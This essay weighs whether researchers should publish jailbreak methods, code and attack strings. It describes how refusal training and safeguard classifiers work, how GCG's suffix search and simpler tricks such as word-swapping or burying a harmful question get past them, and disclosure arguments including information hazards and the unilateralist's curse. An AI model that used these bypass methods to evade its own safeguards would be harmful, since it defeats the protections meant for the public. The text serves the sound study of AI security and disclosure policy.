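# Publishing jailbreak methods and attack code

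## What is released when an attack is published

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets an AI model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon or writing malicious software. University researchers, security companies, hobbyists and AI laboratories all look for jailbreaks, and many publish what they find. A paper may report only that a model failed, or it may also include the method, the program that runs it and a file of prompts ready to paste. Researchers disagree about how much of this material to release because both defenders and people who want to misuse the model learn from it.

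### How a model comes to refuse

Language models learn from huge collections of text, some of it dangerous, so developers train them further in what to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional version of this refusal training, in which the model learns to either answer a request fully or refuse it. But the model decides largely by how the request sounds. The OpenAI team gave o3, one of the company's models, two wordings of the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The model fully answered the dry engineering version and refused the slightly more suspicious one.

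OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5 in August 2025, trains on the safety of the answer instead. In the reinforcement learning stage, where the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones, each answer earns

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where *s* runs from 0 for a severe breach of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and *h* measures helpfulness on the same scale. A dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is, and an unhelpful refusal earns little. For a doubtful question the best-paid response is often general guidance without the operational detail. Yuan and colleagues report safer answers to dual-use questions (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), but no training method has made refusal dependable. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on three small open models. None of the methods produced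 refusal that avoided relying on a few fragile components, left general ability intact and stayed correctable through small edits.

Developers therefore add safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block harmful ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on the results. One screens the request. The other rescores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computing. The successor system, from January 2026, adds about 1%. It uses a probe that needs little computing to monitor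 the model's internal activity during every exchange and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which screens the question and answer together. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the company suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

This kind of layering is called defense in depth, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) presents it as the usual response to the limits of any single technique. It matters for publication because an attack paper often concerns only one layer. The classifier in front of a commercial product may still block a prompt that defeats the model's refusal training.

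### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the model's user. In prompt injection, a related attack, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read on someone else's behalf. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unlock a specific behavior, to universal ones, which work for many kinds of harmful requests.

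An episode from June 2026 shows how much can depend on the difference. Amazon researchers found how to prompt Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak was minor because weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence for it.

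Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because a novice attempting something complicated needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Sharma and colleagues therefore require a universal jailbreak to work reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and to draw out detailed, specific answers. They offered up to $15,000 for one that could answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and no participant got all ten answered at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the safety organization FAR.AI instead calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. Because definitions differ, counts of universal jailbreaks from different groups may not be comparable.

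### How researchers describe and measure attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and can use them to calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the odds of a refusal. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, like a customer typing into a chat window. Attacks also transfer to models other than the one they were developed on, so a prompt developed on a downloaded model may work on a commercial chatbot. NIST points out that transfer makes open-weight models a practical route to attacking closed ones.

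The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer. Another model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such judges can be manipulated, and they checked their own successes by hand.

An adaptive attack is built or tuned against the particular defense being tested. For example, an attacker who learns that a filter looks for threatening language might rewrite the request politely. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers introducing those defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

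### Seven levels of release

An attack artifact is anything a researcher can release about an attack. The table runs from the least to the most finished.

| What the researcher releases | What a defender can do with it | What a misuser still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The bare finding: this model can be jailbroken | Ask for details, watch usage more closely, delay a launch | The idea, the method and all the testing |
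| The class of technique | Write attacks of the same kind and train safeguards on them | Skill at prompting, and the patience to find a version that works |
| The algorithm, in words or pseudocode | Rebuild the attack and adapt it to a new defense | Programming, a judge, computing power and tuning |
| Full code | Reproduce the results and run the attack on other models | Enough skill to run and modify research software, and money for queries |
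| Attack strings: finished prompts or fragments that work when pasted in | Block them and confirm that a fix holds | Almost nothing, while the strings still work |
| A trained attacker model | Generate fresh attacks in bulk | The ability to run a model |
| A packaged tool | Let staff without specialist training test products routinely | The ability to install a program and choose a target |

In an invented example, two researchers discover that a commercial assistant answers questions it should refuse when those questions are placed inside a certain kind of official form. The attack, called Docket, works on 84 of their 100 test requests about one type of weapon.

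The Docket researchers could announce only that figure. Customers would know to be careful, but the developer could not repair much. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, gives a rule of thumb in *Public Awareness*: a disclosure fails if it has too little detail to make the recipient act. So the researchers decide both what to release and who receives it. They send the developer their full transcripts and keep them out of the announcement, much as Timm and colleagues did with the providers whose models they broke.

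If they next reveal that the trick involves official forms, every other developer can now work on the problem. Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, had it write new attacks, and trained their classifiers on the output, so a description alone is useful for defense. It is also useful for misuse. Timm and colleagues assembled their attacks from 67 component techniques, most of which they adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, as were 385 of 500 combinations that experts put together. Neither approach produced any against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The skill a misuser still needs at this level therefore depends heavily on the target. Timm and colleagues' estimate of about $58 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 also assumes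 that the attacker already has their toolkit, which took specialists to build.

The Docket paper could also describe an algorithm in which a program drafts forms, a judge scores the assistant's replies, and the program keeps and varies the best drafts. Other researchers can rebuild this from the text, but it may take them a while. GCG, a well-known white-box algorithm from 2023, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks of this generation as slow, expensive and sensitive to their settings. Releasing the code saves everyone much of that work. Defenders and misusers alike can then check the 84% figure in an afternoon and run the program against a different model.

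Attack strings come next in the table because they are the easiest to use. They also stop working soonest. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, since providers patch the ones that circulate widely, but they expect the underlying mechanism to work with new wording. If the assistant's developer blocks every form in the Docket file, the Docket code can still generate new ones. Strings may therefore be more dangerous than code in the first week after release, but less dangerous after that. Open-weight models are an exception, because nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded.

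The researchers could also train a model to carry out the attack. In the method NIST describes, a model learns to write attack prompts and is rewarded when a classifier recognizes the target's answers as harmful. This requires only query access to the target. Anyone who receives the trained attacker can type in a request and get back a completed form. Adding a menu of target models and an installer would make Docket a packaged tool. By then, the researchers would have had at least seven chances to stop, and each time they could also have waited a few months or limited the release to people they had vetted.

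A release at any of these levels does not give anyone a weapon. A draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which Anthropic published in 2026, distinguishes two kinds of expertise. "Ease of weaponization" covers the skill with language models that an attacker needs once the recipe is known, and "capability gain" covers how far the model's output takes the attacker beyond existing tools. Releasing code or strings mostly affects ease of weaponization. A jailbroken model's output may also be poor. In Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, some jailbreaking approaches lowered the model's score on a set of expert-level science questions from 74% to as little as 32%.

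Capability gain is close to what this debate calls marginal uplift, the harm a release makes possible beyond what misusers could already do. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how capability gain changes over time. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

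### Terms from software security

Many of the terms for these choices come from people who find flaws in ordinary software. A proof of concept is code or a worked example showing that someone can exploit a flaw. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines full disclosure as publishing everything at once, including the proof of concept, with at most a day's warning to the vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first, proposes a timeline, and publishes once a fix is ready or the time runs out.

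In the debate over jailbreaks, full release means publishing the method together with working code and usually attack strings. It differs from full disclosure because it can follow months of private coordination. The software model of disclosure also relies on a vendor who can fix the flaw, and CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a case with no such vendor. CERT/CC issued a notice that attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and then had no obvious party to notify. The inventors of gradient descent do not run the affected products, and nobody has a list of who does.

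### Four answers

Researchers now defend four positions on what to do with an attack like Docket. One is to release everything, including code and attack strings, so that anyone can check the result and build on it. Another is to withhold the potent parts, especially when the attack is universal and the target model can provide dangerous information. A third is to publish what defenders can learn from and delay, alter or restrict the rest. The fourth is that most such papers are not worth writing, because one more demonstration that a model can be jailbroken adds very little to what researchers know.

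## The case for releasing methods and code in full

The GCG attack, which appeared on July 27, 2023, is an example of full release. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a program that writes suffixes, strings of near-gibberish that a user adds to the end of a request. The program swaps tokens and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that has started to agree usually goes on to comply. The team tuned suffixes on small open-weight models and then tried them on commercial chatbots. With several suffixes tried on each request, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 86.6% of 388 requests, GPT-4 to 46.9% and Claude 2 to 2.1%.

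### What the GCG team released, and why

The team published pseudocode for the algorithm, working code, and the harmful requests they had used for testing. Their license lets anyone reuse the code. By April 2025, 3,836 GitHub users had bookmarked the repository and 519 had copied it, according to *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, its entry in the Ecosyste.ms directory of open-source software. In the *New York Times*, Metz (2023) reported that the team revealed some of their suffixes and held back others to limit misuse. That precaution can't have achieved much, because the code was public.

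Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. But the warning was short. Metz reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learned of the methods earlier that week. On the day of release, the programmer Willison (2023) tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT and wrote in a blog entry that it worked. In CERT/CC's terms, the release falls somewhere between full and coordinated disclosure.

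In their ethics section, Zou and colleagues wrote that it was "important to disclose this research in full" despite the risks. Their techniques were simple to implement, had already appeared in similar forms, and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team" that wanted harmful output. Manual jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so they judged the added harm to be small "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as people let language models act autonomously, and they wanted the dangers to be clear. On their project website, they predicted that some of the exact strings would stop working after a while, but they didn't know whether or how developers could address the underlying problem.

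The GCG statement mostly argues that release does little harm. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, who both worked on GCG, made a stronger claim with their colleagues in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Its ethics statement concedes that others could misuse the paper's automated attack but says that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous." It argues that without capable public tools for evaluation, people will build and deploy defenses that look robust but give only a false sense of security. The paper reports breaking 12 such defenses. The statement covers "both our findings and our methods" and doesn't mention code, but its argument about public tools seems to apply to code too.

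Security professionals and hobbyist jailbreakers have added arguments of their own. Put together, the case has four premises:

1. Determined attackers will find the method anyway.
2. Defenders cannot fix what they cannot reproduce.
3. Secrecy shields weak products from scrutiny.
4. Withholding favors large laboratories over independent researchers and small defenders.

All four arguments rest on factual claims that researchers could test, although the last also depends on a view about who ought to have access to knowledge. The claim about determined attackers concerns how much harm release does. If it is false, release does real harm, and the other arguments have to show benefits that outweigh it.

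### Would attackers find the method anyway?

Skilled people find jailbreaks quickly. The best-known hobbyist goes by Pliny the Liberator or Pliny the Prompter. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Pliny posted a working prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after launch. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports Pliny's claim to have got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within two days. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests produced no universal jailbreak of that model, so Pliny's success may have been narrower than it sounds, or Pliny's methods may be better than FAR.AI's.

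Theory also suggests that attacks will succeed. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats them. But the proof doesn't establish how long an attacker needs to find that prompt, so guardrails can still be worth using.

The best evidence against inevitability is that capable, motivated researchers missed GCG, a method that looked simple afterwards. In the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had built such an attack before, given that theirs was a fairly small change to known methods. Their closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, chose one position in the suffix in advance and tried replacements only there, while GCG considers every position. When tested on making one open model produce specific harmful strings,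 AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%. Other researchers, including Carlini and Nasr, had tried automatic search earlier that year and reported that they couldn't get reliable attacks from it. Zou and colleagues suspected that the field had been busy with easier problems, such as fooling text classifiers.

Even if an attack is "ultimately discoverable", publishing it can make it available much sooner. Suppose a second team would have discovered the Docket attack, the invented example with the official forms, eighteen months after the first. Publishing the code at once would then give it to misusers eighteen months sooner, and a developer could do a lot with that time.

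Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 defends public exploit code in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, but he accepts that unskilled attackers run code they don't understand and that this makes exploitation more likely. He argues that strong attackers build their own exploits anyway. If only those attackers know how an attack works, defenders can't test for it or recognize it, and he considers that far more dangerous than many unskilled attackers using public code.

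Supporters of full release can add, as the GCG team did, that amateurs in 2023 did not need GCG because they could already copy manual jailbreaks from the internet. That was a good reply for GCG, but it is not a general reason to publish, because it depends on whether easier attacks work on particular products at the time.

Researchers could test this premise by recording how often separate groups privately report the same technique to a developer, and how much time passes between the reports. A developer with a busy bounty program probably already has this data.

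### Do defenders need the code?

If any dedicated team could have found GCG, OpenAI's security staff could have found it too, or rebuilt it from a one-page summary. The easier a method is to discover, the less a large defender needs its code. So the claim that defenders must be able to reproduce an attack is most convincing when the defenders have few staff or the attack is hard to rebuild.

Security researchers were making this argument before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. A week later, in *Why we release our security research*, researchers at Endgame, a security company now part of Elastic, defended releasing tools that criminals might use. One was a "gym" in which a program learned by trial and error to alter malicious files until machine-learning antivirus software missed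 them. Another was EMBER, a dataset and malware detector that gave attackers something like the source code of a modern antivirus model. The researchers thought that defenders gained more than attackers from seeing the weaknesses. They published the best known defense along with the gym, and noted that attackers had much easier ways past antivirus software.

They also set conditions. Researchers should discuss a release beforehand with people who have no stake in it, notify affected parties early, allow generous time before disclosure, and expect public criticism. GCG does only moderately well by these standards. Attackers in 2023 had cheaper methods, which counts in its favor, but the team gave only a few days' notice and had no reliable defense to publish with the attack.

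The Endgame team's older case for release had limits. The team were less sure about harms that vendors can't patch, such as fake text that deceives readers, and they didn't want "every script kiddie on the internet" to have the full GPT-2. They suggested that an author who thinks a model is dangerous should be able to submit it for review. If the reviewers agreed, the public would get a report with a mitigation strategy.

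McKee argues that AI has strengthened defenders, because a security company can now feed published exploit code to a model and get detection rules within seconds. That works for ordinary software, where an exploit often leaves a recognizable pattern, but a jailbreak is much easier to reword. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that, as far as Pliny knew, no developer had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or a couple of changed words would revive a prompt that had stopped working. A later interview summary from the podcast network TWiT reports that many of Pliny's openly released techniques keep working for months. Both reports rest on the attacker's own account, but they are awkward for Pliny as an advocate of release, because they mean that publication did not get the problem fixed.

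Supporters of full release argue that private reports are often ignored, so sending the developer full transcripts may not be enough, even though only the developer can retrain the model. Infobae, citing *Time*, says that Pliny began posting techniques publicly after several companies ignored private warnings. Supporters can also argue that retraining isn't the only useful response. Zou and colleagues asked whether such attacks should limit where people use language models at all, and a bank or hospital can limit its own use without changing the model.

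Researchers could measure how much the code itself adds by giving one group of defenders a description of an attack and another group the description and the code. They could then compare how quickly each group produces a fix and whether the fix still works when the attack is reworded.

### Scrutiny and Kerckhoffs's principle

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff, who also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, criticizes the products that secrecy protects. Some sellers promise that their guardrails catch 99% of attacks. Schulhoff objects that sellers usually test a guardrail on a fixed set of prompts that other people wrote to attack other models. The guardrail does well because nobody in the test was trying to beat it.

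The argument from scrutiny has a long history in cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the security field's preference for openness to Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule.

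Encryption shows why this works. Anyone can read how a standard cipher scrambles a message. The protection comes from a key, for example 128 random bits, which allows

$$2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

possibilities. A machine that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all. If a key leaks, its owner picks a new one in a moment, whereas replacing a leaked design may take years. It therefore makes sense to put all the secrecy into the part that is cheap to change.

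An AI safeguard has nothing that plays the role of a secret key. Developers do keep the parameters of a safeguard classifier secret, but parameters resemble the design more than the key. They are expensive to produce and shared across many customers, and an attacker learns about them by sending prompts and seeing which get through. A key also separates people who may enter from people who may not, whereas a chemistry teacher and a poisoner use the same text box, and the poisoner can type whatever the teacher would.

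*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, from July 2026, puts this formally. If a safeguard judges only evidence that an attacker can copy, such as the wording of a request or the conversation history, then a model cannot combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access. A trusted credential helps because it adds information that is hard to copy and that predicts how the person will use the answer. It is probably the closest thing to a key that a safeguard could have, but a developer who relies on it gives up open access.

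The security company Sophos has tried a different substitute, which *Locking it down* calls "LLM salting". It makes small changes to each deployment of a model so that a jailbreak written for one copy fails on others. The name comes from password storage, where a salt is a small variation that stops thieves from reusing precomputed guesses. Salting might make published attack strings less useful, but it seems less likely to stop someone who uses published code to generate a new attack on the altered copy.

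A few defenses against prompt injection use information hidden from the attacker. One, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request and compares the two runs. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time without using knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret helped a little.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies well enough as a rule for testing, since a safeguard deserves little credit if it works only while attackers don't know about it. Nasr and colleagues cite the principle for the assumption that the attacker knows how the defense works, and that assumption doesn't require the defense to have a key.

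The principle gives much less support to publishing attack code. Kerckhoffs was writing about whether defenders should rely on keeping a design secret, not whether outsiders should publish ways to defeat it. When cryptographers publish a break in a cipher, its users can usually switch to a better one, but chatbot customers can't do the same if one suffix works on every chatbot. Hall and colleagues themselves accept that hiding how a system works may make attacks harder, but they object to relying on it. They describe a widely held norm of disclosing to different people in stages, with the public last, and they warn AI researchers against simply copying software security procedures.

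Someone who wants to withhold code can therefore agree about weak products and still object that publishing a success rate would be enough to expose them. Advocates of release reply that a vendor can dismiss a number nobody else can reproduce. Hall and colleagues describe a good precedent for release in data anonymization. AOL, Netflix and others released datasets believing that removing names protected the people in them. Companies took the risk seriously only after researchers demonstrated working attacks that re-identified individuals. Those attacks also helped produce better theory, including differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a dataset reveals about any one person.

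The precedent supports public demonstrations more clearly than it supports public tools. Researchers could assess the case for tools separately by checking whether testers who have only a description of an attack reach the same verdict on a product as testers who have the code.

### Who loses when researchers withhold

Large laboratories can hire people to attack their models, and they receive private reports from outsiders. A university group or a small company that builds on someone else's model often has neither advantage. Hall and colleagues add that the terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage looking for flaws, and that some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. If attack code also stays private, the laboratories end up knowing the most about how their own products fail.

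McKee makes a similar point about software. He argues that restricting exploit code leaves the knowledge with well-resourced people with bad intentions, and that by hiding it "we simply disarm ourselves".

Hobbyist jailbreakers hold the strongest version of this view. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a December 2025 podcast, describes BT6, a group of 28 hackers around Pliny and his colleague John V that turns down work if it can't make the data public. Pliny sat out Anthropic's public challenge to break its classifiers, partly because Anthropic would not release the resulting data. Anthropic's refusal is easy to understand, since the data would include the best attacks on a product in use. But as Pliny saw it, volunteers were giving a company valuable research that no other defender would ever see.

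Equal access helps unskilled misusers as well as small defenders. If strong attackers would have found the method anyway, its release makes the most difference to people who couldn't have found it, and that includes both groups. McKee's own column opens with a case from December 2025 in which attackers used public exploit code for a flaw called React2Shell against more than 50 organizations within hours. Small defenders may also be able to do less with the code than misusers can. A company that rents a chatbot can test it, add a filter or switch supplier, but it can't retrain the model.

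Those who favor full release object to the compromise of vetted access, in which a researcher gives the code to universities and small companies without posting it for everyone, because they distrust whoever would do the vetting. A laboratory has an interest in turning away its harshest critics. An anonymous hobbyist with no institution would fail most background checks, even one who, like Pliny, has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. An independent vetting body could address the laboratory's conflict of interest more easily than the exclusion of hobbyists. Researchers could count how many small defenders use public attack code and how many would be rejected by vetting schemes.

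Pliny's case for openness also rests on a view about whether models should have guardrails at all, which no count would settle. In the VentureBeat interview, Pliny called public jailbreaking a "public service" and said that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, is the best chance of patching harmful flaws. Pliny also called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors" and said it would most likely be better to remove them. These positions are compatible if, as the podcast notes have it, real safety work belongs in the wider system and the physical world rather than in the model's refusals. Someone who holds that view loses little when a published prompt defeats a refusal, because they never wanted the refusal there. Zou and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues want safeguards that work, so for them every release has a downside that the benefits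 must outweigh.

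## The case for withholding potent attacks

Zou, Nasr and their colleagues accepted that their releases could help people misuse models, but judged that the benefits were larger. People who favor withholding think this judgment is wrong for a small class of potent attacks. These are, roughly, universal jailbreaks that work reliably on a model able to give real help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack.

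Advocates of withholding potent attacks argue that safeguards mostly stop people with little skill, who are also the people a finished prompt or tool helps most. Nobody can recall a prompt or program once it is public, and the developer may need months to fix the weakness or may fix only part of it. Advocates also argue that some harms are so large that even a small added chance of one outweighs a lot of research benefit.

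A version of this view predates chatbot jailbreaks. In Axios' 2018 article *Computer science's public safety question*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said one reason to suppress a computer science result is that it might be hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, agreed that selective openness would set research back but thought it was worthwhile. The GCG attack meets Scharre's test fairly well, and its release was defensible mainly because cruder jailbreaks already worked.

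### Who a finished attack helps

A misuser has to get past a model's safeguards and then do something with the answers. A trained chemist may not need the model, and an experienced jailbreaker may not need anyone else's prompt. Safeguards matter most against people with neither skill, and a prompt that works when pasted in lets those people get past them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a proposed standard for testing models, frames the decision to publish as a question of whether the release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to exploit it. In the invented Docket example, the 84% figure documents a weakness, while the file of working forms makes it easy to exploit.

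But many amateurs can jailbreak a model without a published prompt. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) describes successful attacks that take no technical skill, such as swapping a forbidden word for an innocent one or placing a harmful question between harmless ones. If these methods are enough, publishing a prompt gives amateurs little extra help.

This is a good objection when the target is as easy to break as Grok 4.5 was in FAR.AI's tests. But better-defended models can be broken too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. An unskilled attacker would gain far more from that jailbreak than from another one for Grok. Publishing a working jailbreak therefore becomes riskier as safeguards improve, because fewer people can find one themselves.

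Withholding the code may also protect less than it used to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable code, and acknowledges in its impact statement that this may lower the barrier to misuse. A researcher who publishes the full algorithm but withholds the code may delay misuse only by the time it takes someone to use such a system. To withhold a potent attack effectively, researchers probably have to keep back part of the method as well.

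### Releases are permanent and fixes can be slow

The Docket researchers can withhold their forms now and publish them later, but they can't take them back after publication. This is a reason to wait whenever they expect to learn something soon, such as whether a fix holds. But waiting leaves customers using a product without knowing about its flaw.

The permanence of publication matters less for jailbreak strings that a developer can block than for attack code. But even after a good fix, misusers keep the answers they have already collected.

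Researchers disagree about how long fixes take. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) announced a cipher-based attack on commercial models. The team held back the findings to give companies time, and described such attacks as "inherently complex to fix". When the UK AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the companies it had warned at least six weeks earlier were still working on mitigations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, however, think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and they dispute Google's claim that such fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. They point out that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

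If they are right, delaying publication by a few months removes most of the danger to closed models. If the cipher researchers are right, some attacks may stay potent for years, and waiting for a fix would be close to never publishing. A very slow fix also weakens the case for withholding, because customers most need a warning when the developer can't repair the product. Developers don't routinely publish how long their fixes take, so outsiders have little evidence beyond cases like these.

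### Small chances of very large harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this debate one of its standard terms in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without help. An attention hazard comes from pointing people toward something potent, even if it is already public.

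All three apply to Docket. The file of forms is a data hazard, and the news that official forms fool the assistant is an idea hazard. A table showing which models are easiest to break would be an attention hazard, because it saves a misuser the search. Researchers often defend a release by saying that every component was already in the literature. Bostrom would reply that picking out and announcing the few that work can still add risk.

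Calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has dangers of its own. But he also argues that risks to humanity's survival can deserve substantial concern even when they are very unlikely. Those who would withhold potent jailbreaks apply similar reasoning to disasters well short of extinction. On a simple expected-value view, a release is worthwhile only if

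$$B > \Delta p \cdot L$$

where *B* is the benefit of releasing, *L* is the size of the possible disaster, and $\Delta p$ is how much the release raises the chance of it. Suppose the Docket forms add one chance in 10,000 of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected cost is 10 lives, which is a lot to ask of a research paper.

The weak point of this argument is $\Delta p$. If publication adds only one chance in 10 million of the disaster, the expected death toll falls to a hundredth of a life, and no one has the data to tell these two cases apart. Publication might also lower the chance of the same disaster by leading developers to build better safeguards. That reduction would be multiplied by the same 100,000 deaths, so a larger potential harm raises the stakes of withholding as well as publishing.

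Supporters of withholding can argue that a private report gives the developer what it needs, while public release also reaches people who would misuse the attack. This argument is convincing when one company runs the model, but less convincing when thousands of organizations run their own copies of an open-weight model, because a researcher can't privately warn all of them.

### The unilateralist's curse

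Often several teams know about the same weakness, and any of them can make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if every team cares only about the common good. Each team's estimate of the value of releasing contains some error, and the team with the highest estimate goes ahead even if the others hold back. The problem resembles the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the item.

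Suppose 20 groups hold the Docket attack and its release would in fact do net harm. Each group is careful, with only a 5% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe, and the groups make their mistakes independently. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Each group gets the decision right 19 times out of 20, and the attack still comes out nearly two times in three.

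If one group resolves never to publish, the chance that at least one of the 20 groups publishes by mistake falls only from 64% to 62%. If all 20 halved their error rate, it would fall to about 40%.
Getting it down to 5% would require each group to make the mistake only about once in 400 decisions. People who take the unilateralist's curse seriously therefore want shared rules as well as individual restraint.

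The 64% depends heavily on independence. Real groups read the same papers, test the same models and ask the same colleagues for advice. In an earlier version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, note that people in actual cases are likely to have information that isn't independent. If the 20 groups always made the same mistake together, the chance of a release would be just 5%. If they took their lead from five advisers, with four groups following each, it would be

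$$1 - 0.95^{5} \approx 0.23$$

The chance that at least one group errs could exceed 64% only if one group's mistake made the others less likely to err, which seems unusual, so 64% is near the top of the plausible range for these numbers. But if the groups tend to make the same mistakes, a group that asks the other 19 for a second opinion will probably hear its own mistake repeated.

The example also assumes that 20 groups have the attack. If that many honest researchers have found it, some misusers may have too, in which case a release adds less harm. The curse is most worrying for attacks that research groups can discover and most misusers cannot, so Scharre's test applies here too.

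Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which groups in these situations should be less willing to act alone. Groups could pool their evidence before anyone decides. They could also require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where estimates have a typical error of 1, four groups do best if each acts only when its estimate of the net benefit exceeds 1 rather than zero. Or each group could imagine a vote among everyone able to release the attack and follow the majority, even while still disagreeing with it. Pooling evidence about jailbreaks is awkward because telling the other groups may itself spread the attack, a problem the paper recognizes for hazardous information generally.

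Bostrom and colleagues admit that some history counts against the principle, since mavericks have often brought about progress against the wishes of their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a similar vote on leaking the Pentagon Papers. They reply that old pressures toward deference may have kept unilateral action in check, and that those pressures are now weaker in science, where people win prizes for being first. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that plenty of pressure to conform remains and that people who urge caution should point to specific harms. This seems at least partly right, because the 64% calculation assumes that the release is harmful and so can't be evidence that it is.

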